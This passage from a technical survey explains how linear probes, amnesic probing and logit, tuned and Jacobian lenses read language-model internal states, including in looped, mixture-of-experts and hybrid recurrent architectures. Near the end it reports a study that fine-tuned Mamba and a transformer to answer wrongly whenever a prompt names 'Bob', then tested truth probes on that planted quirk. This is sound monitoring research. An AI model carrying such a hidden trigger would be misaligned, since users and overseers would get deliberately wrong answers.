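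None of these baselines shows how the probe will perform on other kinds of text, which matters most if the probe is to monitor a deployed model. A useful test set breaks the link between the label and its usual wording. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to predict which capabilities a user's request calls for and tested them on 220 requests with misleading wording. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probes got every part of the label right in 60.5% of cases. Three text classifiers, one of which used sentence embeddings from another neural network, did so in 35.9% to 38.6% of cases. This result is better evidence than a high score on ordinary requests that the probes read something the model had computed.

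### Removing what the probe found

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that a property can be decoded from the model's states. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer identified the right candidate out of about 50 in 73.9% of the trials in which the model had named a wrong one. Higher probe accuracy also doesn't mean that a property is more important. In *Beyond Decodability* (2026), probes on a speech model recovered the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but these figures don't show which of the two shapes the states more.

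Amnesic probing tests causal use by removing the property from the states and measuring the change in the model's behaviour. Elazar and colleagues used an algorithm called iterative nullspace projection. It trains a linear probe with weights $W$ and removes everything the probe responds to,

$$h' = h - W^{+}W h,$$

where $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse. It then trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats this until no probe does noticeably better than the most common label. The model continues from the altered state.

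Removing many directions can damage a model regardless of what they contain, so Elazar and colleagues also removed equal numbers of random directions. The table gives their results for BERT's final states, which have 768 dimensions. Before any directions were removed, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly because the words were not masked in this setting.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
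|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could easily find the starts and ends of phrases, but removing that information did no harm. Removing information about parts of speech clearly did. The evidence for grammatical relations is weak, because the procedure removed 738 of 768 dimensions and random removal was nearly as destructive. When BERT had to predict hidden words, both kinds of removal lowered accuracy to 4.7%. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with importance, although six is a small sample.

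A second control checks whether removing the property also removed other information. Elazar and colleagues gave the property's true value back to the model and retrained its last step. Performance mostly recovered, but it reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so the removal had also destroyed other information.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared the original algorithm with two newer methods that remove less of the representation: mean projection, which removes the differences between class averages, and LEACE, which makes the smallest change that prevents any linear classifier from predicting the class. Random removal did more damage than the original algorithm in two of three cases, but never did more damage than the newer methods. The paper recommends starting with mean projection because it needs less computation.

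If removing the property has no effect, the model may still have used it in earlier layers, as Elazar and colleagues suspect for phrase boundaries, or it may read a nonlinear copy that survives the removal. Inspecting the probe's weights cannot replace an intervention. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) analysed a probe for true and false statements and found that the features that best matched its direction were not necessarily those that drove the model's behaviour.

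### A count that the probe finds and the logit lens misses

In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) applied a probe and the logit lens to the same states and got very different results. The study covers Pythia-410M, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Its main data are 4,320 synthetic prompts that ask, for example, how many cats a passage mentions, where the answer is 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 or 12. For each prompt, Garcia averaged the states at the tokens that mention the animal and fitted a ridge regression to predict the count.

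In Qwen3-8B, the probe explained up to 99.7% of the variation in the counts ($R^2 = 0.997$). On the same averaged states, the logit lens peaked at 23.4% accuracy at layer 21 (layers are numbered 0 to 35), even though it was restricted to the number tokens from 1 to 20. No single position in the model holds such an averaged state. At the last token, where the model answers, the lens peaked at 41.6%, and the final output was correct 38.6% of the time.

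$R^2$ and accuracy are on different scales. For these six counts, an $R^2$ of 0.997 means a typical error of about 0.2, so rounding nearly always gives the right count. At layer 0, the $R^2$ of 0.977 means a typical error of almost 0.6. The readouts can be compared more directly using a probe at the last token of layer 2, whose rounded predictions were right on 96.0% of prompts with counts from 1 to 9, so the gap between the readouts is not just an effect of the different scales.

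#### The geometric explanation

If the direction that encodes the count is orthogonal to the unembedding rows for the digits, changing the count has no direct effect on the digits' logits. Garcia measured the cosine between the probe's direction and the rows for the numbers 1 to 20. Its absolute value averaged 0.016 and did not exceed 0.032 at any layer. Random directions gave 0.013, while a probe for the token the model was about to produce gave 0.115. Two other ways of estimating the count direction gave 0.038 and 0.040, about three times the random value but still small.

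Garcia attributes this to training, which moves each digit's row towards the average state that precedes the digit. Most digits in ordinary text belong to dates, lists and the like. Training the digit rows further on arithmetic barely changed the cosine, but training them on counting raised it from 0.007 to 0.028 and raised accuracy from 24.5% to 51.5%.

A probe recovered four different counts perfectly, but an affine map to the final states, a close relative of the tuned lens, did no better than chance. This is expected because the map approximates the final state, which does not favour the right digit either.

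#### The repair

Garcia first retrained only the nine unembedding rows for the digits 1 to 9, which contain 36,864 parameters. For a second repair, Garcia used LoRA, a method that trains small additions to existing matrices, on the query and value matrices of the attention layers. This repair involved training 7.67 million parameters.

| Qwen3-8B, counting entities | Best of nine digits | Best of all tokens | Free generation |
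|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 13.7% | 0.0% | 7.2% |
| Nine digit rows retrained | 60.7% | 60.3% | 0.0% |
| LoRA on attention | 96.0% | 91.7% | 83.1% |

The 60.3% comes from a version trained specifically to outscore the other tokens, and the 83.1% also includes character counting and addition. On three easier tasks, the nine-row repair reached 98 to 100% when only digits were considered as outputs. It failed completely in free generation because the model began with other words and produced no digit within the length limit. Garcia therefore treats this repair as a diagnosis and the LoRA version as the practical fix.

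The results show that the count a probe reads can differ from the model's answer, but they give weaker support to the geometric explanation. On more natural prompts in chat format, Qwen3-8B answered 88.7% correctly, but the average cosine was just as low (0.015). Near-orthogonality in the probed layers therefore does not by itself prevent a correct answer, since later layers or later tokens can convert the count into a usable form.

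Some of the lens results also look doubtful. Garcia reports that LoRA improved the correct digit's median lens rank at the last layer from 55,980 to 1. In another test, the correct digit ranked between 9th and 93rd in the unmodified model's output. The last-layer lens ranking should match the output ranking, so different prompts or a normalization error may explain the discrepancy.

Garcia omits an important baseline, the probe's results on an untrained model. Shuffled labels gave an $R^2$ of about −0.04, which rules out simple overfitting. But the count is a surface feature that a program could get by counting the word "cat". Even an untrained attention layer that averages over earlier tokens encodes the share of them that are "cat", and a linear probe might be able to recover the count from this when passages vary little in length. Adding the probe's prediction to the digit logits raised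 accuracy to 98.7%, but this shows only that the probe was accurate, because the intervention supplied the answer.

The probes also did not find one general count direction. The directions fitted on synthetic and on natural prompts had a cosine of only 0.11, and digit rows trained on natural prompts did not help on synthetic ones. On multi-step school mathematics problems, the $R^2$ was close to zero. A probe that is nearly perfect on one kind of counting prompt may thus not work on another.

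### Why linear decoding works in transformers

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) propose an architectural explanation for why linear readouts succeed even though transformers contain many nonlinear steps. Attention moves content between tokens through a product of two matrices, and the unembedding is also a matrix. They argue that any feature read through such a linear interface must lie in a subspace that stays the same in every context.

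Their theorem concerns features that occur in more than one context and that a linear interface can decode. Let $f(c)$ be the value of the feature in context $c$, and $M$ the matrix of the interface. Decodability means that fixed weights $\phi$ and some function $g$ exist such that

$$\phi^\top M h(c) = w_f^\top h(c) = g(f(c)), \qquad w_f = M^\top \phi.$$

If a feature has the same value in two contexts, their states have the same component along $w_f$. This direction depends on the feature and the model's weights but not on the context, so it can be used to read the feature in any context.

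The proof is correct but establishes less than the paper's title suggests. Linear decodability is part of the definition, so the theorem cannot show that models store features linearly. It shows that if one linear map can read a feature in all contexts, it does so along a fixed direction, which is nearly the same statement. The informal argument behind the theorem, that training should favour states the model's own linear parts can read, is more convincing. But it does not cover the comparison of queries and keys, which Saurez and colleagues exclude, or the MLPs, which can combine several linear measurements nonlinearly.

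They also derive the prediction that the state for a word such as "France" points in the direction of the corresponding feature. The best attention head in Llama-3-8B sorted animals into six classes with 84% accuracy, using directions taken only from the class names. However, finding that head requires labels, so the method still needs some supervision.

#### The premises in linear-attention layers

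The theorem assumes a standard transformer, and Saurez and colleagues tested only such models. Gated DeltaNet layers meet some of the premises:

| Premise | Full attention in a standard transformer | Gated DeltaNet in a hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Layers add their output to the residual stream | Yes | Yes |
| All positions share the same weights | Yes | Yes |
| The model computes logits with a linear unembedding | Yes | Yes |
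| Content moves between tokens through a linear map | Yes, for given attention weights | Only in part |

For given keys, queries and gates, a DeltaNet layer also returns a weighted sum of earlier values. But standard implementations pass the values through a nonlinear function before storing them, and a gate then multiplies each coordinate of the output by a factor that depends on the current token. The gate can change a feature's direction as well as its strength. Some hybrids also gate the output of their full-attention layers, so those layers don't fit the premise either.

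The argument therefore still applies to what the unembedding reads from a hybrid's residual stream, if the model sums layer outputs in the usual way. It does not guarantee a fixed direction for information passing through a linear-attention layer, so results for hybrids have to come from probes fitted separately for each layer and position.

### Information that a linear probe misses

The paper by Saurez and colleagues also contains a clear case of information stored nonlinearly, so that a linear probe mostly misses it. They trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97 and replaced the unembedding with an MLP. The MLP was right about 95% of the time, while a linear probe on the same states was right about 20% of the time. In the runs where the model arranged the numbers in a circle, the linear probe also succeeded.

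For example, suppose that two coordinates of a state are each 1 or −1, and the property is whether they are equal. The four possible states are the corners of a square, with equal pairs at opposite corners. No straight line separates the equal pairs from the unequal ones, so the best linear classifier gets three of the four right. The product of the coordinates is 1 when they are equal and −1 when they are not, and an MLP in the next layer could easily compute it.

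*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) trained linear probes to recover each number in a sequence from a recurrent network's final state. The probes were nearly perfect for simple recurrent networks but less accurate at some positions for GRUs and LSTMs, which use gates to control their memory. The gated networks may have stored the numbers at those positions nonlinearly or lost them.

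*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that a failed linear probe doesn't prove information is absent. *Model Internal Sleuthing* fits an MLP probe alongside each linear one, and a much better result from the MLP suggests nonlinear storage. But the MLP also memorizes more easily, as it did on ELMo, so both probes should be trained on the same control task with random labels. If the MLP's gain over the linear probe is as large on the random labels as on the real ones, that gain isn't evidence of nonlinear storage.

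## Adjusting for transformer designs that change the residual stream

The logit lens assumes that each token has one vector, that every layer adds to it, and that the unembedding converts it to logits at the end. Several transformer designs break one of these assumptions, regardless of the type of attention they use. Before running any readout, researchers can usually tell from a model's configuration file and code which of these designs it uses.

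### Post-layer normalization

The original transformer normalized the stream itself after every addition, unlike today's pre-norm models. If $u_k$ is the output of the $k$-th attention part or MLP, the update is

$$h_k = \mathrm{norm}_k(h_{k-1} + u_k).$$

The final state is then no longer a plain sum of what the layers added.

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) uses the logit lens only on pre-norm models. In a post-norm model, even layers that added nothing would change the reading, because their normalizations would still multiply each coordinate by a learned weight. For example, if each of 48 normalizations has a weight of 1.01 for one coordinate and 0.99 for another, the first grows about 2.6-fold relative to the second. A token ranking that drifts with depth in the same way on every prompt is a sign of this problem.

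In a post-norm model, the closest equivalent of the logit lens passes the state through the remaining normalizations, skips the layers between them, and applies the unembedding. Normalizing a state a second time with the same weights would apply those weights twice. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* avoids this by normalizing a state only if it is not already the output of a normalization layer. A tuned lens or Jacobian lens accounts for the later weights in its matrix. Few published tests cover post-norm models, so these adjustments need checking on the model being studied.

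Some models normalize each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, and people call this post-norm too. This doesn't rescale the stream itself, so the logit lens needs no adjustment.

### Tied and untied embeddings

A model with tied embeddings uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to score output tokens, while an untied model learns a separate matrix for each. With tying, a state that still resembles its input embedding tends to give the input token a high score, because a vector has a large dot product with itself. This probably contributed to the repeated input tokens in BLOOM and OPT-125M, which both tie their embeddings. GPT-2 also ties its embeddings but rarely showed the problem, so tying does not always cause it.

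In a tied model, the input token's rank before the first layer is the baseline for its rank in later layers. In an untied model, such as *DeepSeek-V4-Flash (EasyDeL)*, the state can still contain an input token that doesn't show up when the state is read with the unembedding. A simple way to look for the token is to multiply the state by the embedding matrix instead.

### Several parallel residual streams

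Hyper-connections give each token several residual-stream vectors instead of one. DeepSeek V4-Pro and V4-Flash have four, according to Raschka. If $X_\ell$ is the matrix whose rows are the four streams, the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the update as

$$X_{\ell+1} = B_\ell X_\ell + C_\ell F_\ell(A_\ell X_\ell).$$

Here $A_\ell$ combines the streams into one input for the layer $F_\ell$, $C_\ell$ distributes the layer's output across the streams, and $B_\ell$ mixes the streams with one another. The model computes all three partly from the current state, so they differ between tokens.

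A phrase like "the state at layer 20" is therefore ambiguous. A researcher could read a single stream, the blend that the layer receives, or the sum of all four. The sum has a useful property. DeepSeek constrains the rows and columns of $B_\ell$ to add up to one, so mixing moves content between streams without changing their total. With $\mathbf{1}$ as a column of ones,

$$\mathbf{1}^\top X_{\ell+1} = \mathbf{1}^\top X_\ell + (\mathbf{1}^\top C_\ell)\,F_\ell(A_\ell X_\ell).$$

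The sum of the streams behaves like an ordinary residual stream with each layer's output multiplied by a positive number, so it is a reasonable default for the readout. If the model merges its streams with unequal weights before the unembedding, the readout should use the model's own merging step instead.

Reading only one stream can mislead. In *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the streams of V4-Flash on 512 web texts. After the first layer, the average cosine between two streams was about 0.40, so the two can easily give different top tokens. The streams that layers mainly read from also changed with depth, from streams 0 and 1 (at 32 of 44 attention and MLP sites in the first half of the model) to streams 2 and 3 (at 36 of 42 sites in the second half). A heatmap of stream 0 could therefore make a concept seem less relevant in later layers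 when those layers are just reading other streams.

Following one stream from layer to layer makes more sense in the second half of the network. When Zhao and colleagues switched off the mixing between streams in layers 22 to 42, perplexity rose by only 1.9%, compared with 41% when they did the same in layers 0 to 21, so each stream mostly carries its own content forward in the later layers.

### Mixture-of-experts layers

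A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the MLP with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few for each token. V4-Flash has 256 experts, of which it selects six, plus a shared expert that is always active. The layer's output is added to the residual stream as usual, so the logit lens, the tuned lens and linear probes need no change. The Jacobian lens is less reliable because a derivative cannot capture a switch from one expert to another.

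Suppose that a router selects expert 1 when a coordinate $x$ is positive and expert 2 otherwise. At $x = 0.01$, the derivative describes only expert 1. Lowering $x$ by 0.02 switches the router to expert 2 and may change the output abruptly. Averaging over contexts also combines derivatives from different experts, which may partly cancel. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a router in the model's first few layers that selects experts by the token's identity and not by its state, so this problem does not arise there.

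*J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of fitted lenses for eight models, includes a modified lens for V4-Flash. Its backward pass treats the router's output and the stream-mixing coefficients as constants and multiplies the gradient through the shared expert by four. The developers chose these settings because they gave the best readings among several candidates. The lens was fitted on only 25 prompts, and the settings were selected for their readings, so its readings need confirmation on new prompts. A companion release, *DeepSeek-V4-Flash*, also contains a lens with ordinary derivatives, which lets researchers check whether a reading depends on the modifications.

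Interventions can also change which experts a token uses. It helps to record each token's experts before and after the intervention. If they changed, repeating the test with the original experts held fixed separates the effect of editing the concept from the effect of switching experts.

### Looped transformers

A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times, which adds depth without adding parameters. "Layer 20" then refers to several states, one for each pass. Wang and Reid (2026) point out in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* that standard recording code keeps only the last of these states, because each pass overwrites the previous result. They instead numbered every application of a layer separately, as if the model were one long stack.

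The study covered two looped models, Ouro-2.6B and Huginn. Ouro-2.6B runs its whole stack of 48 layers four times and was trained with the output head (the final normalization and unembedding) applied at the end of every pass. Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, has two initial layers, a repeated core of four layers, and two final layers called the coda. It feeds the encoded input back into the state at every repetition. It was trained with a varying number of repetitions, and the output head was applied only after the coda.

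#### At the end of a pass and inside it

Wang and Reid applied the logit lens to eight chat prompts and the models' replies. They measured how often the lens's top token matched the next token in the text.

| State | Top token matches the next token |
|---|---|
| Ouro, inside a pass | 1–7% |
| Ouro, end of a pass | 64–71% |
| Huginn, repeated layers | 15–25% |
| Huginn, after the coda | 63% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (not looped), layers 8–40 | At most 9% |

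In Ouro, being at the end of a pass matters more than being close to the output. On ordinary text, the reading at the end of the third pass agreed with the model's final top token 92% of the time. The reading one layer before the end of the fourth pass agreed only 71% of the time, despite being 47 layers closer to the output.

This happens because training required the output head to work only at the end of each pass, so each pass finishes by converting its results into the coordinates of the unembedding. The next pass then converts them into a different form. Wang and Reid traced this with a prompt about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot". The first pass showed only words such as "boots" and "footwear", but from the second pass onwards, a Jacobian lens fitted to the end of the same pass showed "Italy". Mapping the middle of the second pass to the middle of the third with an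 average Jacobian lost "Italy", although both states contained it. A lens fitted to the final output showed only punctuation throughout the first three passes. Ouro therefore needs a separate Jacobian lens for each pass.

In Huginn, what a lens decodes depends on which of the four core layers produced the state. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the logit lens with a "coda lens", which runs the state through the coda before unembedding it. On arithmetic questions, the logit lens decoded the output of the fourth core layer into words such as "friendships", while the coda lens decoded the same state into digits. For the first core layer, the logit lens gave digits and the coda lens gave words such as "answer".

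The coda lens results make sense because the coda only receives the output of the fourth core layer. The logit lens results are less certain. Wang and Reid found that the logit lens gives the correct next token its highest probability at the fourth core layer, where Lu and colleagues found the worst readings. The two studies used different prompts and measures, which may explain the conflict. Anyone applying these lenses to Huginn should plot the four core layers separately.

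Lu and colleagues also looked for intermediate results in 67 arithmetic problems that Huginn answered correctly. The intermediate result did not rise in the rankings before the final answer did, so they found little evidence that the model works through the steps in order.

#### Small models with known intermediate steps

With natural text, it is rarely clear which step a model should have reached after each pass. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) therefore trained small looped models to follow a given number of links around a ring of 16 nodes. After each pass, they applied the model's output head and, separately, linear probes.

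In one model with four layers and eight passes, the output head gave the node for step $t$ after pass $t$. The node's probability rose from 0.53 at step 4 to 1.00 at step 7. But the head tracked the steps in only one training run for each of the three configurations tested. In the other runs it showed only the final answer, although probes detected the intermediate nodes in most of those runs. A looped model may therefore have computed an intermediate step even if the logit lens doesn't show it. Sesodia and colleagues suggest that this partly explains the Huginn result.

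They tested causal use with activation patching, copying the state from a run on the same ring with a different starting node into the original run. In two of three training runs, the model always gave the other run's answer if the patch came after the second pass or later. In the third, this required a patch after the sixth pass. With a state from a different ring, a model that relied only on the current node should continue from that node along its own links. This happened more often than chance in only one of five training runs, and there in at most 19% of cases. The patched state probably contains more than the current node.

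Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, trained two kinds of looped model to follow chains of relations between entities. In the first, the logit lens at the answer position gave the correct intermediate entity after every pass, even on chains longer than any in training. In the second, each entity appeared at the position of the relation that led to it, so reading only the answer position would have missed the intermediate steps. Patching supported both findings. In the second model, replacing the state at the fifth position changed the final answer as expected in 73.4% of 64 questions with 14 steps.

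These studies suggest that the output head can read an early pass if training sometimes applied it at that depth. Ouro's training did this directly, and Huginn's did something similar by varying the number of passes. In Liang and colleagues' first model, the number of passes matches the length of the input, so a middle pass on a long question is at the same depth as the last pass on a shorter one. Training for their second model also varied the number of passes. Sesodia and colleagues' models always ran the full number of passes, and their readings were the least consistent. However, the models differ in many other ways, so confirming this explanation would require a controlled comparison.

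#### Interventions and steady readings

Later passes of a looped model can undo an intervention made in an earlier pass. Wang and Reid swapped concepts in Ouro, for example one country for another, and counted how often the answer changed to match. Swapping them in passes 2 to 4 worked in 38% of 192 trials, compared with 21% when they swapped them only in pass 2. When the pass 2 swap failed, the new answer had a median rank of 7 at the end of that pass but fell to 44 by pass 4, while the original answer returned to first place.

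Removing a single concept direction in pass 2 left all 42 answers intact, but removing ten directions in the same pass left only six answers intact. A test of whether the model uses a concept should therefore apply the edit in every remaining pass.

A reading that stays the same over many repetitions can also wrongly suggest that the model has stored its answer. When Huginn was asked for the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" was readable from the second or third repetition to the last. Wang and Reid then tested Huginn on pairs of prompts that differed in one word. Partway through a run, they replaced the input that Huginn feeds back with that of the other prompt. The model switched to the other prompt's answer in all 30 tests, even when the replacement began at repetition 12, so it keeps recomputing its answer from the input rather than simply storing it.

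A Jacobian lens fitted to Huginn works only on states within about two repetitions of the one it targets. Because every repetition uses the same weights, a lens fitted for one repetition can be reused for any other repetition that is the same distance from its target. Huginn's code starts each run from a random state, and it can run the repetitions without tracking gradients, which makes every derivative through them zero. It gives no warning of either problem, so Wang and Reid fix the random seed and check that the Jacobians are nonzero at every repetition.

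### Training a model to be readable

Instead of adapting the readout to the model, developers can train the model to be easier to read. In Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, each MLP unit combines two values between 0 and 1 as "A and B" or "A and not B". A penalty on $v(1-v)$ pushes each value $v$ towards 0 or 1. By itself this penalty backfired, for a reason visible in its average:

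$$\mathbb{E}[v(1-v)] = \mu(1-\mu) - \mathrm{var}(v),$$

where $\mu$ is the average of $v$. The penalty is zero for a unit that switches between 0 and 1 depending on the text, but also for one stuck at 0. Training produced many stuck units, and the model got worse. Requiring a minimum variance from each unit fixed this. In the resulting model, 78% of the MLP values and 50% of the attention value channels were close to 0 or 1 and varied with the context.

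The individual units became easier to interpret, but the residual stream still needed a tuned lens in the middle layers. Only about half of the MLP values corresponded to a recognizable category of words. Oskin reports no loss of quality compared with a conventional model. Another variant makes the units more independent, so one edit can change a concept without affecting others. It also prevents the model from reusing shared components, and Oskin did not measure how this affects performance on unfamiliar combinations of concepts.

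Ouro's extra supervision made the states at the end of each pass readable, but states inside a pass remained hard to decode. It is unknown how much the supervision reduced performance, if at all, because measuring this would require a matching model trained without it.

In a small experiment, Sesodia and colleagues trained ordinary 32-layer transformers on the ring task, with and without an added prediction loss at layers 8, 16 and 24. At the learning rate they used for the looped models, two of five runs solved the task with the extra loss and none did without it. At a lower rate, four of five runs solved it without the extra loss. In the lower-rate runs they probed, nearly all the intermediate nodes became readable only from layer 25 onwards, whereas with the extra loss the first ones became readable at layer 10 or 16. The extra loss seems to have changed how the model solves the task as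 well as how readable it is, so findings from a model trained this way may not apply to an ordinary one.

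## Reading the residual stream of recurrent and hybrid models

Replacing attention with a recurrent layer keeps the residual stream, so all four readouts apply with the same formulas to recurrent models such as Mamba and RWKV, and to hybrids such as Qwen3.5. These models may differ from transformers in the depth at which information reaches the position being read, and in whether the state at that depth is in coordinates that the readout can use.

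### What carries over and what has to be shown again

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose argue that the logit lens and the tuned lens depend only on the transformer's pre-norm residual blocks, which modern recurrent models also have. Researchers had already used linear probes to extract predictions from the middle layers of ResNets, image classifiers with residual connections but no attention.

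The formulas make sense by this argument, but whether they give good readings depends on training, so recurrent and hybrid models need their own measurements.

The Jacobian lens needs its own tests because it averages effects on later positions, and in a linear-attention layer those effects have to pass through a recurrent state that decays. Causal tests also need repeating, since several consecutive linear-attention layers may together perform a computation that a single attention layer performs in a transformer.

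### Setting up a reading on a hybrid

The first step is to list the type of every layer, which the configuration file usually gives. The definition of a layer varies between models. A Qwen3.5 layer contains a token-mixing part and an MLP, but in Nemotron-H, Nvidia's family of Mamba hybrids, each of these is a separate layer. One Nemotron-H model has 52 layers, 28 of which mix tokens, and only four of those 28 use attention. Because "layer 26" means different things in the two designs, comparisons between them should use the fraction of depth or count only the token-mixing parts.

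The state is best read after every layer. Qwen3.5 repeats its layer types in groups of four, so saving only every fourth layer, as researchers often do to reduce storage, would always sample the same place in the group. Also reading the state between the token-mixing part and the MLP shows which of the two caused a change.

The two layer types should then go into separate series on the plot, showing changes and not raw values. If $m_\ell$ is the measurement after layer $\ell$, such as the probability of the right answer, the change is

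$$\Delta_\ell = m_\ell - m_{\ell-1}.$$

Raw values would hide most of the difference between full-attention and linear-attention layers, because the residual stream after a linear-attention layer still contains what earlier full-attention layers added. The change from one layer to the next also varies with depth in ordinary transformers, so the fairest comparison is between a full-attention layer and the linear-attention layers next to it.

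The last step is to check how the software treats the final normalization. *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (2026) notes that version 5 of the transformers library returns the last hidden state already normalized, so code that normalizes every saved state will normalize the last one twice. To check for this, the paper compared the lens output at the last layer with the model's own output. The cosine similarity between the two was at least 0.99999 in all 60 runs of the main protocol, and at least 0.9992 in settings where some models ran at lower numerical precision.

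TransformerLens, a widely used library for recording internal states, can fold the normalization's weights $\gamma$ into the next matrix, so that the normalization step only has to divide. According to the documentation in its *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.qwen3_5 module*, the library disables this folding for Qwen3.5. A lens function written for folded models would omit $\gamma$ when applied to Qwen3.5 and could rank tokens in the wrong order. Calling the model's own normalization module avoids this error.

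### Mamba, RWKV and tied embeddings

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose trained tuned lenses for Mamba models with 790 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters and for an RWKV-v4 model with 3 billion, and compared them with lenses for Pythia transformers. All the models were trained on the same corpus, the Pile, and the lenses were trained on a slice of its validation set.

As in transformers, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its perplexity fell steadily with depth. The paper plots the perplexities but doesn't tabulate them, so readers can see which lens did better but can't calculate exact ratios.

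At the same fraction of depth, Mamba's tuned lenses had higher perplexity than those of RWKV and Pythia at all sizes. The cause could be Mamba's tied embeddings, which the other models lack, rather than its recurrent layers. In the smallest Mamba, the tuned lens returned the input tokens in early layers. With the logit lens, Mamba did much worse than RWKV in early layers but about equally well in later ones, as tied embeddings would produce. Recurrence alone cannot explain the early gap, because both models are recurrent.

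Probes also transferred to a different kind of prompt. The researchers fine-tuned Mamba 2.8B and BTLM-3B, a transformer trained on the same corpus, to answer wrongly whenever the prompt contained the name "Bob". They trained probes for the correct answer on easy questions that mentioned "Alice", then tested them on hard questions that mentioned "Bob". Averaged over eleven tasks, logistic regression probes had an area under the ROC curve of 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on the transformer. Probes based on the difference between class averages had 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on the transformer.

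For logistic regression on contrast pairs, the paper's summary gives 0.76 for Mamba and 0.52 for the transformer. But the transformer's scores on the eleven tasks average about 0.71, so most of this gap is probably a reporting error. The remaining differences are small and come from one model of each kind.

The study excluded StripedHyena, an early hybrid, because it contains attention, so the results don't show what happens when recurrent and attention layers alternate.

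### A jump at the first retrieving attention layer

There seem to be no published logit-lens or tuned-lens curves for Jamba, Kimi Linear or Olmo Hybrid. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) report a close equivalent for Qwen3.5-9B in *Who Asks, Who Answers*. They cut the model off after a chosen layer and fed the state directly into the final normalization and unembedding. They call this pruning, but the calculation is the same as a logit lens.

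Their prompts listed eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. They scored the reading by which of the eight values had the highest logit, and rescaled accuracy so that guessing gives 0 and the full model gives 1:

$$\text{normalized accuracy} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/8}{\text{accuracy of full model} - 1/8}.$$

This stayed at 0 through layer 18, rose to 0.67 at layer 19, a full-attention layer, and reached 0.94 after 24 of the model's 32 layers. Accuracy on six multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense rose gradually and was at 0.47 of its full value after 24 layers. The jump is therefore specific to looking something up in the prompt, and a plot for a different task may not show it.

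Interventions by Zeng and colleagues support an explanation other than wrong coordinates for the failed reading at layer 18. They used 100 pairs of prompts with the same dictionary but different questions. In each pair, they replaced the last-token outputs of the linear-attention parts of layers 16 to 18 in the first prompt with those from the second. The model then answered the second prompt's question in 99 of the 100 pairs.

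These layers therefore supply the key to look up, and layer 19 uses it to find the value. A lens that ranks only the eight values would read at chance at layer 18 even if its coordinates were perfect, because the value has not yet reached the last token. A chance-level reading after a linear-attention layer does not mean that the layer contributes nothing. A probe for the requested key would be a better readout at layer 18.

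The same experiments show how causal tests can mislead. Replacing the output of any single layer from 16 to 18 never changed the answer, but replacing all three nearly always did. Removing all three left accuracy at 100% because later full-attention layers recovered the answer, but the correct value's lead over an alternative fell from 23.8 to 11.6 logits. Causal tests on hybrids should therefore intervene on the whole group of linear-attention layers and measure logits as well as final answers. In Granite 4.0 1B, IBM's Mamba-2 hybrid, replacing one layer's output was enough to change the answer in 93% of cases, so the division of work within a group varies between models.

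Zeng and colleagues also located the full-attention layers that do the lookup in six Qwen3.5 models. Layer numbers in the table start from 0.

| Qwen3.5 model | Linear-attention layers | Full-attention layers | Where the lookup happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B and 2B | 18 | 6 | 15, 19, 23 |
| 4B and 9B | 24 | 8 | 19, 23, 27 |
| 27B | 48 | 16 | 39, 43, 51, 59 |
| 35B-A3B | 30 | 10 | 27, 31, 35 |

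The lookup begins between about 62% and 70% of the way through each model. There are full-attention layers before that point, so a jump does not have to occur at the first one or at every one. These positions come from simple key-value questions, so they are good places to look for jumps on similar tasks, but they may differ for other readings.

### Probes show the same steps in matched models

The jump in Qwen3.5 could still be specific to that family. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, trained a transformer and six hybrids on the same data with the same schedule. Each hybrid alternates full attention with Gated DeltaNet, Mamba-2, Lightning Attention (a simpler kind of linear attention) or attention limited to a window of recent tokens.

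They hid one of eight numbers in a text of about 16,000 tokens and trained a separate linear probe on the last token's state after each layer. The table shows accuracy in percent for the middle layers of 18-layer models, where chance is 12.5%. In the hybrids, odd-numbered layers use full attention.

| Model | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 10 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
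| Transformer | 16.5 | 47.7 | 95.3 | 92.8 | 92.3 | 89.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid | 27.1 | 74.4 | 63.8 | 60.0 | 58.1 | 77.5 |
| Mamba-2 hybrid | 13.8 | 16.7 | 15.1 | 61.7 | 53.6 | 78.2 |
| Lightning hybrid | 23.0 | 67.0 | 64.5 | 89.1 | 80.2 | 82.2 |
| 128-token-window hybrid | 33.1 | 76.6 | 61.5 | 75.8 | 69.1 | 85.0 |

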